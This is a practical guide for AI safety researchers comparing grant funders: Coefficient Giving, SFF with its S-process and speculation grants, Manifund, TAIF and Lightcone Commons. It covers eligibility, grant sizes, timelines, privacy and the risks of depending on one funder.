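# Choosing among AI safety funders: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Long-Term Future Fund's successors, SFF and Manifund

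## What to know about the funders and your own project before comparing

AI safety work aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical research, work on laws and company policies, and programmes that train people for both. AI companies and governments pay for part of it, and charitable grants fund much of the rest. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make these grants.

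Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Manifund is a website where people post projects publicly and donors choose which to fund. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants from 2017 and announced its closure in August 2026. People who would have applied to it can now turn to the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), part of the grantmaking programme EA Funds, and Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders share applications and split the cost of grants.

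### What a grant pays for

A grant to one person is usually a stipend that covers living costs during some months of research, study or career change. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, makes such grants to people moving into full-time AI safety work. They generally start at $20,000 and can reach $200,000, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest last updated on 1 November 2026. A project grant pays for one defined piece of work. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists a $60,000 project grant from June 2025 for an AI blogging fellowship at the magazine Asterisk.

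General support funds an organisation or research group as a whole, covering salaries, rent and other expenses. Nearly every entry in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* is for general support. An application for general support depends more on the team's record than a project application does, because the funder is not funding a specific piece of work.

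Many donors can give only to charities, or find it much simpler to do so. A person or project without charity status can use a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers the grant for them, normally in return for a share of the money. In 2025 SFF recommended $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to the field, and named the sponsor Ashgro as the recipient. It also recommended $230,000 for research by an individual, David Lorell, through Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind Lightcone Commons.

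A request for proposals (RFP) is a funder's public call for applications on a stated subject, usually with a deadline. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* has no deadline and stays open until further notice. It covers training programmes, events, media and similar work. It is not primarily for direct research, so Coefficient Giving could reject a good research proposal because it doesn't fit the call's subject.

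Some calls begin with an expression of interest (EOI), a short application that the funder uses to decide whom to invite to send a full proposal. Open Philanthropy ran one such call, now closed, which accepted EOIs from academics, nonprofits, people in industry and independent researchers. An EOI saves applicants with no chance from writing a full proposal, but it adds a stage for everyone else.

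### Who decides

Salaried staff decide on grants at Coefficient Giving and, on a far smaller scale, at TAIF. As Open Philanthropy described the process before it changed its name, one investigator talks to the applicant and other people, asks for written material, writes up the case for the grant and takes it to colleagues for a decision. Larger grants are investigated more deeply. An applicant therefore has to convince the investigator and also supply the arguments the investigator will need to persuade colleagues, since the applicant won't be at that meeting.

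Often there is no application. Coefficient Giving's staff mostly approach potential grantees themselves, though they also read unsolicited proposals, according to its *Apply for Funding*. As of 1 November 2026, Manifund counted 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grant teams, while TAIF had one full-time employee.

People in the field disagree about how much this shortage of staff matters. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from an organisation that Coefficient Giving largely funds, warns that limited grantmaking capacity could delay much of the new money by years. The LTFF's closing announcement, *Closing the LTFF* (2026), says that evaluators' hours are not the largest bottleneck and that the field more badly needs people who notice important things that others have underrated. For a small applicant, the shortage of hours is probably the more pressing problem,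 because evaluating a $30,000 request can take a good part of the effort needed for a $3 million one.

SFF and Lightcone Commons use panels. Each member separately sets out which projects deserve money and how much, and a method called the S-process combines these priorities into one list of grants, without a committee vote. An unusual project can therefore do well if a few members strongly support it. In 2025 SFF recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety nonprofit. The three members of the Freedom Track, one of SFF's specialised panels, accounted for $1,561,000 of that, the six on the Main Track for $46,000, and the three on the Fairness Track for nothing.

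Your project first has to get funders' attention. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), a recommender who has served in four SFF rounds reports that the panel received over 200 applications in 2026, and that each recommender was expected to work 30 hours. Reading every application in that time would leave about nine minutes for each. He says he spent far more than 30 hours and still felt he had too little time. Lightcone Commons lets its evaluators skip anything outside their interests.

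Manifund's regrantors each have a budget and decide alone. Manifund counts 22 of them, who have made 331 grants totaling $5.1 million, or about $15,000 per grant. An answer can come quickly because only one person has to be persuaded, but much depends on finding the right person. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, for example, describes how one grantmaker considers only work that might delay or avert an unaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people and with goals at odds with theirs. That grantmaker would not fund a careful study of bias in today's chatbots, but another might.

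Funders that use panels may also let individuals approve grants. SFF has about 40 people who can each approve quick Speculation Grants, typically from a budget of $400,000. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025), approval can in principle come within a week, but there is no fixed timeframe. Lightcone Commons has a similar arrangement for what it calls direct grantors.

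### How large the grants are

Manifund's bulletin allows a rough comparison. The means below are simple divisions of its totals.

| Funder | Period | Total | Number | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $409M | 232 grants | about $1.8M |
| SFF | 2025 | $34.3M | 88 grants | about $390,000 |
| Manifund | 2025 | $5.9M | 144 projects | about $41,000 |
| LTFF | 2025 | $1.2M | 20 grants | about $58,000 |
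| LTFF | lifetime, from 2017 | just under $35M | over 820 grants | about $43,000 |

Manifund calls many of its numbers best guesses, and they change between editions. In the summer of 2026, the same bulletin listed $400 million over 226 grants for Coefficient Giving and 89 grants for SFF, which give nearly the same means as the November edition. For Manifund itself, it listed 234 grants, with a mean of about $26,000, whereas the November edition counts distinct projects. One project may receive several small grants, so the newer figure is closer to what an applicant wants to know. Coefficient Giving's public database is also incomplete, as it omits a $160 million grant that the funder announced in July 2026.

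The larger problem is that a few very large grants pull a mean up. SFF publishes the amount of every grant, and in 2025 they ranged from $15,950 to $2,035,000. Eight of the 88 grants were over $1 million and made up a third of the money, while 61 were below the mean. The median was about $240,000. Coefficient Giving's grants range from $12,000 to $160 million, so its mean of $1.8 million is an even poorer guide to what a newcomer might get.

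These figures are also for 2025, and budgets have grown since. SFF's main 2026 round recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, an average of about $549,000. Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to give about $1 billion in 2026.

The bulletin also covers other funders. As of 1 November 2026, BlueDot Impact and the GTR AI Safety Fund, a German programme for individuals and young organisations, took applications at any time. The OpenAI Foundation had no application route for AI safety work, and the Astralis Foundation did not accept unsolicited requests. Longview Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences had no AI safety call open, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had no open application. Macroscopic accepted emails but did not answer most proposals.

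### What to settle about the project

Applicants can rule out most unsuitable funding routes before writing an application by checking five facts about their project: its legal form and country, how much money it needs, when it needs the money, whether the work can be public, and who can vouch for it. For example, a researcher in Poland with no organisation behind her might be looking for money in early December 2026 to study whether language models behave differently when they detect signs that they are being tested.

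Your legal form can rule out a funder immediately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) cannot recommend money for an individual without a fiscal sponsor, and the agreement with the sponsor must exist before the application goes in. An individual without that agreement can't apply to SFF yet but can still consider Lightcone Commons, which accepts individuals and provides fiscal sponsorship itself if the work qualifies as charitable (Habryka, 2026).

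Her country helps, because Habryka describes sending money to Russia or India as close to impossible, and the same researcher in Bangalore would probably lose this route. Founding a Polish company would create a different problem, because SFF ordinarily recommends funding for companies only in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. There is some reason for these restrictions. *Closing the LTFF* reports that unusual grants, including those to individuals and companies, took disproportionate time and created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund.

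She needs two sums, the smallest that would be useful and the full amount. For example, $25,000 might buy a four-month pilot and $120,000 a year's work with an assistant. Both fit TAIF, which typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* uses the example of a first $25,000 that decides whether a pilot runs. A Manifund regrantor might pay for the pilot and leave the rest to other funders. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders of new AI safety organisations, starts at $200,000, so both sums are too small. If she names only the full amount, a funder who would gladly have paid for the pilot may refuse.

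Her savings last until mid-February 2027. That rules out the next Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round even if she finds a sponsor, because a round takes six to eight months from launch to recommendations. Payment then typically takes about 20 business days for charities, and checks can add one to three months. As of 1 November 2026, TAIF's stated response time was six to eight weeks, with a warning on its application form that answers were taking longer than usual. An application sent now might be approved in late January, and she would still have to wait for the bank transfer. Manifund is the safer choice for the pilot because its grants can go through in days.

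Manifund is an option only if the work can be public, because it publishes proposals and grant write-ups. A study of how models behave under test would normally be suitable, but one likely to produce a working method for disabling a model's safeguards would need a different funder. TAIF can agree with a grantee to leave a sensitive grant out of its public database. Lightcone Commons asks funders to treat applications as sensitive, but every participating funder can read all of them, which may be more readers than the applicant wants.

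Publicity can still help a project raise money. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* says early public comments by two regrantors probably helped Timaeus, a research organisation, raise more from SFF. That is plausible, though Manifund has an interest in saying so.

Last, she needs someone to vouch for her. Barnes, an experienced grant evaluator, lists giving no references as a common mistake, because evaluators often contact referees and can struggle to verify an applicant's claims without one. *What's wrong with grantmaking* quotes a similar test of how strongly people who have worked with the applicant endorse them. If a regrantor already trusts her former supervisor, one conversation between them could settle a $25,000 request. If her only referee is a professor whom nobody in AI safety knows, a regrantor has much less evidence to judge her by. TAIF is then the better prospect despite the wait, because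 its open call is meant for people without an introduction.

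## Applying to Coefficient Giving for a large grant

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Until then it had worked mainly for one donor, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the main practical change is that its internal programmes became funds that other donors can join. Its AI safety fund is the Navigating Transformative AI Fund.

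For AI applicants, the source of the money has hardly changed. Coefficient Giving (2025) expected its partnership with Good Ventures to grow. Coefficient Giving later reported that other donors gave more than $200 million through it in 2025, but the Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that outside donors' money had until then gone mostly to global health. When Coefficient Giving invited AI governance proposals, it offered to share good ones with more than 20 other philanthropists. Each of them gave far less to AI governance than Coefficient Giving did and usually wanted to fund only a narrow range of projects, according to a footnote preserved by the grants directory Granted AI. Letting Coefficient Giving share a proposal still makes sense unless the project is sensitive, since one of those donors might like a proposal that Coefficient Giving turns down.

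### Which calls are open

The technical safety and governance calls, which most researchers would look for first, have both closed. The table gives the date of the latest notice for each open call.

| Call | Status | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Closed 15 April 2025 | Research projects, computing, new labs |
| AI governance | Closed 25 January 2026 | Policy and legal research, training, general support |
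| Capacity building for AI risks | Open until further notice (August 2026) | Training, events, groups, media |
| Career development and transition | Listed as open (May 2026) | Graduate study, professional training, self-study |
| Programmes and events | Open until further notice (March 2026) | Fellowships, courses and conferences on catastrophic risks and other subjects |
| Project Tailwind | Open (September 2026) | Founding AI safety organisations |

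Coefficient Giving may issue another request for proposals (RFP) for technical AI safety work. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an undated description of a placement for trainee researchers, lists drafting part of a future RFP among the tasks. Coefficient Giving says in a notice now on its governance *Request for Proposals* that more RFPs are likely, but gives no date. It adds that its staff are spending more of their time looking for important gaps themselves.

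Directories can be months out of date. Granted AI's *Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy)* still listed the governance call as open in May 2026. The table's career development entry comes from the same listing, so it is worth checking the funder's own site before writing anything. The programmes and events entry comes from the University of Washington's *New Coefficient Giving Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* (2026), posted on 19 March.

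None of the open calls fits the Polish researcher's study well, since even Coefficient Giving's broad capacity-building call is not mainly for direct research. Career development funding might cover her four-month pilot if the pilot's main purpose were to move her into the field, but she would have to make that case honestly.

At Project Tailwind, which is for founders who need more money than she does, Coefficient Giving aims to decide quickly but does not expect to answer every submission. It also automatically filters out submissions flagged as AI-generated. Asking a model to polish one's English may therefore be risky, and plain, slightly awkward sentences are probably safer.

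### From the first form to the money

The 2025 technical safety call shows how a full application works. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas and starred its favourites, such as experiments on models that pretend to share their developers' goals during training. It set a high bar for three areas, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. The list leaned towards subjects the evaluators already knew, so unfamiliar ideas needed more explanation.

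Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and staff expected to reply within two weeks. Staff told some applicants to revise and resubmit. Those invited to submit a full proposal sent their research plans, organisational structure, timeline and budget, preferably within six weeks. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would probably be enough. For a larger one, staff also wanted to discuss their biggest doubts. They aimed to decide within roughly two months of receiving the full proposal.

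According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, staff investigating a grant ask the applicant why the work would matter, what difficulties they expect and what they would do with grants of different sizes. A typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. Once the investigator's write-up is ready, senior colleagues often decide within one or two weeks.

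Conditional approval does not guarantee the money, because an outside partner still has to complete legal checks, but more than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have eventually received funding. In 2024 the median wait for payment after approval was 22 days for individuals and for US nonprofits other than universities, 40 days for foreign nonprofits and 76 days for foreign universities. A Polish university lab that took two weeks to write its full proposal could expect to wait about five and a half months from EOI to payment. It should not start spending early, because Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* rules out charging the grant for expenses incurred before its official start date.

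That is too slow for many small projects, and Coefficient Giving accepts part of this criticism. The head of its AI and biosecurity work reports removing steps that added delay (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. An initial $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days from first conversation to approval. But Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and an unknown applicant shouldn't expect that speed. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving still expected most capacity-building decisions to take up to three months.

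### What staff look for

Coefficient Giving published detailed criteria for its governance call. At the EOI stage, staff looked mainly at the theory of change (how the work would make a catastrophe less likely) and the applicant's track record and judgment under uncertainty. Later they also examined the budget and the project's risks. They wanted applicants to pick out the serious risks, because a long list of everything that might go wrong shows little judgment.

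A newcomer could make up for a limited track record with a promising and tightly defined project. Coefficient Giving suggested naming advisers with relevant expertise, who can also serve as references if they know the project well enough to answer questions about it. It generally preferred researchers who worked with an established institution. Organisations seeking general support had to meet a higher standard, and their plans had to resemble work they had already done well.

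Coefficient Giving also lists hits-based giving among the concepts essential to its grantmaking. A hits-based funder accepts that many grants will achieve little, because a few great successes can make up for them. Suppose $500,000 for a training course has a 90% chance of producing 10 units of benefit, while the same sum for an untested research idea has a 5% chance of producing 400. The expected values are 0.9 × 10 = 9 and 0.05 × 400 = 20, so the funder should choose the research even though it will probably fail. If the funder made 20 such independent grants, there would still be a 36% chance that none succeeded, which a large funder can withstand more easily than a small donor.

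The answer depends heavily on the 5% chance of success, which nobody can measure precisely. If the true chance is 2%, the research is worth only 8 and the course is the better choice. For goals that are hard to measure, Coefficient Giving relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparisons than on formal calculations. An applicant whose project is unlikely to succeed should explain why it could and name an early result that would make success look more or less likely.

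Some good projects may also look too embarrassing to fund. Coefficient Giving's communications staff advise grantmakers on the risks of potential grants, which is some reason to worry that it is too protective of its reputation. But it invited governance proposals from across the political spectrum and expected many strong applicants to disagree with its own staff. It can also fund projects that involve lobbying. Applicants with contentious projects would do well to raise the obvious objection and answer it.

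### How much to ask for

For a first governance grant, Coefficient Giving usually preferred to give $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then consider more after seeing results. It wanted other funders to pay for anything below $200,000 a year, but accepted smaller requests that those funders had rejected. Grants from the technical call typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. For capacity building, Coefficient Giving gives no dollar range and considers anything from small grants for individuals to multi-year grants for organisations.

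Coefficient Giving's awards vary far more in size than the ranges in its calls. Longterm Wiki reproduces a database entry for a $7,275 contract in November 2024 for the organisation Sage to write forecasting questions about AI progress. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A newcomer would do better to start from the ranges in the calls.

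### Getting in without an introduction

Coefficient Giving says it finds most of its grantees itself, and the available figures fit that claim. The $40 million planned for the 2025 technical call was about a ninth of the $351 million it committed that year to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. In 2026 its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical lab, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Both were already grantees, and staff had encouraged them to propose bigger plans. Applications may account for a larger share of the number of grants than of the money, because open calls often produce small grants.

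Unsolicited proposals have the worst prospects. The figure of 1–2% funded applies only to the science and global health fund, according to Granted AI's copy of the application page. For its other funds, including the AI one, Coefficient Giving says that it rarely funds unsolicited proposals and may not reply. The 1–2% figure doesn't indicate the odds in an open call, and Coefficient Giving encourages people who are unsure whether their project fits its capacity-building call to apply anyway.

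An unknown applicant should therefore use an open call whenever one fits. If none does, a small grant from another funder can pay for a first result, which is a much better reason to contact a grantmaker than an idea alone. It may also help to ask what the grantmakers want done. According to MATS, the technical team's work includes talking to potential grantees and pitching neglected projects to them, so a skilled researcher without a finished proposal could be useful to the team. Jake Mendel, a programme officer on the technical team, also mentors researchers through MATS.

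Being close friends with a grantmaker is not a reliable way to get a large grant, because Coefficient Giving may bring in an independent reviewer or remove an investigator from the case if there is a conflict of interest.

### Reporting and renewal

For most Coefficient Giving grants, the investigator asks for an update by phone or form, commonly every six months. Some small grants have no check-ins. Coefficient Giving does not require formal written reports by default, but legal rules can require them for grants to individuals, companies and foreign organisations without US tax-exempt status, and for grants that involve lobbying.

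The check-ins with the investigator deserve more care than any annual reports requested by the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pays some of the grants. Coefficient Giving typically doesn't see these reports and doesn't use them to decide on renewals, so it advises grantees to spend as little time on them as possible.

The same guidance limits overheads, such as general administration, to 10% of a project's direct costs at universities and typically 15% elsewhere. A university that normally charges more must agree to the lower rate, so it's best to ask before applying. Grantees must return any project funding left unspent at the grant's end date unless they get an extension, which they should request at least a month ahead. Grantees with general support do not have to return unspent money.

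Before renewing a grant, Coefficient Giving investigates again, focusing on progress since the last grant. This can be quicker than the first investigation. Founders funded through Project Tailwind can ask for more money whenever their work is going well, even if their first grant hasn't run out. Other grantees should start the renewal process several months before their money runs out, because investigations take a long time.

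### The risk of depending on one funder

A grantee can do good work and still lose its funding because the funder's priorities change. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for using AI to improve forecasting. Its *Request for Proposals* records that the call had closed by 7 February 2026. By 25 February the organisation was winding down its whole Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. It kept evaluating the proposals it had received, but anyone who had planned a career around the fund had to look for other funding.

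Coefficient Giving's size makes such decisions more serious, because few other funders can replace a grant of several million dollars. It says it wants more donors in the field and prepares lists of grants for them, particularly in areas where it thinks funding should come from more sources. More donors would reduce the dependence on Good Ventures' money, but they would do less to diversify judgment if they chose from lists drawn up by the same staff. The donors interested in AI governance usually had other advisers too.

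Funders who disagree on other things may also lose money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main funder, both have much of their wealth tied to AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, makes a similar point about the new money many grantees hope for. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but that projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which Anthropic has since done.

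A commenter on Chen's questions suggests that a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be much less valuable if AI had stalled. But an organisation would still have salaries to pay. A grant from SFF protects it if Coefficient Giving loses interest, but to guard against a fall in AI shares it also needs cash reserves or a donor whose money comes from outside AI.

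## Applying through the S-process at SFF and Lightcone Commons

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for simulation process. Each recommender states how much every additional dollar to a project would be worth, and the recommenders then take turns giving to the project where they value the next dollar most. They usually value a project's later dollars less than its first ones.

In this invented example, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $200,000 to give away in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much each of them values a project's first and second $100,000, regardless of who gives it.

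| Project | Ana: first step | Ana: second step | Ben: first step | Ben: second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Y | 6 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to X, which she values at 10. Ben gives $100,000 to Y, which he values at 9. Ana now values another $100,000 for X at 4, another $100,000 for Y at 2 and a first $100,000 for Z at 3, so she gives to X again. Ben gives his last $100,000 to Z, which he values at 7. X ends up with $200,000, and Y and Z with $100,000 each.

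X gets the most money even though Ben gives it nothing, and the result would be the same if he had scored X zero. If he and Ana had averaged their scores instead, his zeros would have moved $100,000 from X to Y. One strong supporter can therefore be enough, and making one recommender enthusiastic helps an applicant more than making several mildly favourable.

The example also shows why an application should explain what the later money would buy. If Ana had valued X's second step at 2, she would have given that $100,000 to Z, and X would have ended up with half as much.

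### How the method works in a real round

In a real SFF round, the recommenders' budgets are not fixed in advance. Jaan Tallinn, the funder, states how much he values deferring to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts. The recommenders discuss the projects and revise their scores until the last meeting. In an earlier round, they voted on which topics to discuss, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

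The 2025 results fit the lesson about strong supporters. Of the 88 grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 30 were funded entirely by one track each. AI Safety Camp's $200,000, for example, came from the Freedom Track alone. That track had three recommenders, so we can't tell from the figures whether one person was responsible for the grant, but the nine recommenders on the Main and Fairness Tracks can't have been.

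Opposition doesn't block a grant either. At least two recommenders publicly disendorsed the grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, and the company still got $667,000.

When twelve people judge a project, the most enthusiastic may be the one who has overestimated it most. Tallinn can limit the damage by giving less money to recommenders whose judgment he trusts less, but he first has to notice their mistakes. SFF accepts some of this risk to fund projects that a committee would reject.

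In 2025 SFF added a simulated recommender that used the average of all the recommenders' scores, giving projects with broad support another way to get funding. It supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, a research nonprofit, but only about a tenth of the money in the whole round.

### SFF's 2026 round and the next one

For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20–40 million. The main round had three tracks:

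| Track | Expected budget | Recommenders | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $10–20M | 6 | Any work that serves SFF's mission |
| Freedom | $2–4M | 3 | Preventing AI from concentrating authority |
| Fairness | $2–4M | 3 | Using AI to empower the disempowered |

The three budgets add up to $14–28 million. The main round's recommendations came to $63.13 million, more than twice the top of that range. The 2025 total was also well above SFF's estimate. An announced budget that looks small is not a good reason, on its own, for applicants to ask for less.

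Three separate theme rounds, with $2–4 million each, covered climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. SFF expected to announce their results by the end of November 2026. Few AI safety projects fit these themes, and SFF does not consider theme round applications in the main round.

Applicants can flag their project for the Freedom or Fairness Track, but the choice probably matters little, because recommenders in every track can fund any eligible application in the main round. In 2025 the Freedom Track's members recommended $13.99 million, while applications flagged only for that track got $1.11 million from all tracks combined.

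The main deadline was 22 April 2026. SFF planned to announce recommendations in September and pay before the end of the year, so a successful applicant could have waited about five months for an answer and up to eight for the money. SFF allows six to eight months for a round. It accepts applications all year and automatically moves late ones to the next round, but its 2026 terms don't give a date for that round.

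SFF can recommend money for charities in any country except those considered adversarial to the US. Companies must already be incorporated and have a bank account, and SFF may offer them an investment instead of a grant. SFF normally accepts companies from only four countries, but it may make exceptions, possibly in return for a stricter commitment to open-source development.

SFF does not give applicants individual guidance, but those who still need a fiscal sponsor can look for one in the 2025 list. Ashgro, for example, received all or part of eight grants on behalf of other projects. The Polish researcher could ask Ashgro whether it accepts people in her position and, if they reach an agreement, apply for the next round.

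### Speculation grants

Applicants can get money before the round ends through a speculation grant. The normal SFF application automatically includes a request for one, and most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. Late applicants can still get one while they wait for the next round.

It also guarantees the application a place in the round if the approval comes no later than two weeks after the deadline. For the 2026 main round, the cutoff was 6 May. Without one, an application gets in only if a recommender adds it directly, which SFF says is rare.

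SFF reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant, so applicants who don't get one will probably not be evaluated. The share of all applicants who get one can be much lower than 95%. For example, if 500 projects apply, 200 get speculation grants, and recommenders add five others, then 98% of the 205 evaluated applications have a speculation grant, although only 40% of applicants got one.

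In 2025, 82 of the 88 recommended grants were listed with a speculation grant. The speculation grants ranged from $10,000 to $520,000, with a median of $40,000. The list leaves out projects that got a speculation grant but were not recommended in the round, so the median for all speculation grants may be different.

A speculation grant is normally an advance on the final recommendation. AI Safety Camp had already been awarded $20,000, which SFF deducted from its $200,000. If the speculation grant is larger than the final recommendation, the grantee keeps the full speculation grant. The Secure AI Project had a speculation grant of $520,000 and a recommendation of $383,000, so it got $520,000.

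Some of the people who approve these grants publish their names or contact details. An applicant could write to one whose interests fit the project and briefly explain why the money is needed before the round ends.

### Matching pledges

SFF may offer part of a grant as a matching pledge, which requires the project to raise money elsewhere. The applicant chooses a rate and a deadline for each pledge. At a 2x rate, for example, SFF's funder adds $2 for every $1 from outside donors, up to the amount of the pledge.

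In 2025, 29 projects received matching pledges totaling $8.83 million. Applicants who accepted these pledges got a boost in the S-process, because the software also counted the benefit of the outside money they would have to raise. That fundraising requirement can be large. FAR AI accepted a $719,000 pledge that paid $0.25 per outside dollar, so it needed to raise about $2.9 million by 30 September 2026 to claim it in full. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of $3 per outside dollar and needed only $90,000 to claim $270,000.

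The announced total can therefore be much larger than the money a project can rely on. SFF recommended $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation, but $994,000 of that was a matching pledge and the other $20,000 was its speculation grant. A small organisation can accept a pledge fairly safely if it already has donors ready to give, but without them, hiring people in expectation of the matching money is risky.

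It is also unclear how much new money these pledges attract. One former SFF applicant, commenting on the announcement of Lightcone Commons, argues that much matching doesn't really change what donors give. Some donors would have given anyway, and in those cases the boost rewards a project for money it was already going to get.

### How Lightcone Commons differs

SFF's rounds are mainly for one funder, while Lightcone Commons has several. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes how a good project can go unfunded when each donor waits for the others to give first. Donors prefer to give last because they then have more money left for projects nobody else will fund.

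Lightcone Commons therefore makes interested funders split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder with $3 million wants a project to have $100,000, and a funder with $1 million wants it to have $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000 in total.

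The project gets $150,000, not the $250,000 total of the two amounts. If a second funder is interested, the first pays less and can spend the savings on other projects. To get more than $150,000, the applicant has to convince somebody that the project could use more.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, published a tentative list of funders in *Lightcone Commons* in July 2026. Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave as much. Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million and planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. Two anonymous donors together offered at least $5 million. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund and the LTFF offered about $2 million each, and two other people offered about $300,000 between them. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million.

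Much of the money thus comes from the donors behind SFF and Coefficient Giving, but different people may judge the application. A project that Coefficient Giving's staff turned down could still appeal to an evaluator whom Moskovitz trusts. The evaluators overlap more with SFF's. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz were SFF recommenders in 2025 and among the first evaluators at Lightcone Commons.

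Funders can choose projects themselves or defer to evaluators, who receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them. Lightcone Commons charges funders another 3%. Both fees come on top of the grant, so the grantee doesn't pay them. The evaluators' fee gives them a reason to impress funders, which can differ from choosing good projects.

The application has four required sections: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved, and logistical details. Applicants can edit it after submitting. They don't need a speculation grant, and Lightcone Commons has no special tracks and gives no boost for matching pledges. Individuals can apply without a sponsor. Companies can apply too, although some funders give only to charitable work.

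Staff read each application first and add star ratings, subject tags and a score from Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It is safer to write the application yourself, as at Project Tailwind. One commenter asked whether the staff's preferences would determine where the money went. This is a reasonable concern, since evaluators may skip applications and will probably skip those with low ratings first.

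The nonprofit Ought also sponsors a separate application route for some projects. Anyone who uses the form at Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* also enters the standard round, so a project on how people form and check beliefs might as well apply there.

Lightcone Commons still warns that it probably can't send grants to India. A commenter suggested paying Indian researchers for services under a contract, which might avoid the country's restrictions on foreign donations. Habryka thought this might be much easier and promised to look into it. Until he reports a solution, applicants in India should ask before relying on this route.

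### How long Lightcone Commons takes

Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, and recommendations were planned for about 23 October. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the grants were decided and published a report on what the round funded. That report is a better guide for future applicants than Habryka's July forecast.

After the launch, a commenter objected that two months of evaluation and a new round every three months would make people wait two to five months, longer than at other major funders. Habryka replied that only the first round needed a closing date. Once applications were accepted continuously, he expected the wait to average about two months. He also hoped to move to monthly rounds, probably in early 2027, which would cut the wait to two or three weeks.

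His arithmetic is plausible. If people apply at random times and a round ends every three months, they wait a month and a half on average, plus the time the evaluators need for the last applications. But monthly rounds are only a plan, and evaluators would have to read new applications much more often.

For the Polish researcher, the date of the next deadline matters more than the average. In his announcement, Habryka promised an answer by about 23 January 2027 to anyone who missed the first round. He also described a deadline two months before each set of recommendations, which would have fallen on 23 November. If that deadline applies, her early December application may have to wait until April. Habryka's reply suggests that the deadline doesn't apply, but she should ask.

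A January decision might still be too late for her. Applicants should receive the money within a month, according to the announcement, but funders have two months to send it. Her savings run out in mid-February, and the money could arrive in late March.

A direct grant could help, because funders can give trusted people a budget to make grants without waiting for the round. If one of these people gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into that person's budget. Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round, but in later rounds he wanted most successful applicants to get some of their money within one or two weeks. The researcher should not rely on this money for rent until Lightcone Commons has shown that it can pay that quickly.

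### Privacy, feedback and reporting

SFF may show an application to its advisers, affiliates and anyone it asks to evaluate the application, in the current round or a later one. It may also share applications with other funders who might be interested. It asks for permission before sharing them more widely.

At Lightcone Commons, funders, evaluators and direct grantors can see every application by default. They may show applications to outside referees and may publicly reveal that someone applied. Applicants should leave out sensitive information and ask evaluators to contact them for it. Funders may publish their grants, and evaluators may publish how much they wanted a project to receive and how much of that amount it got.

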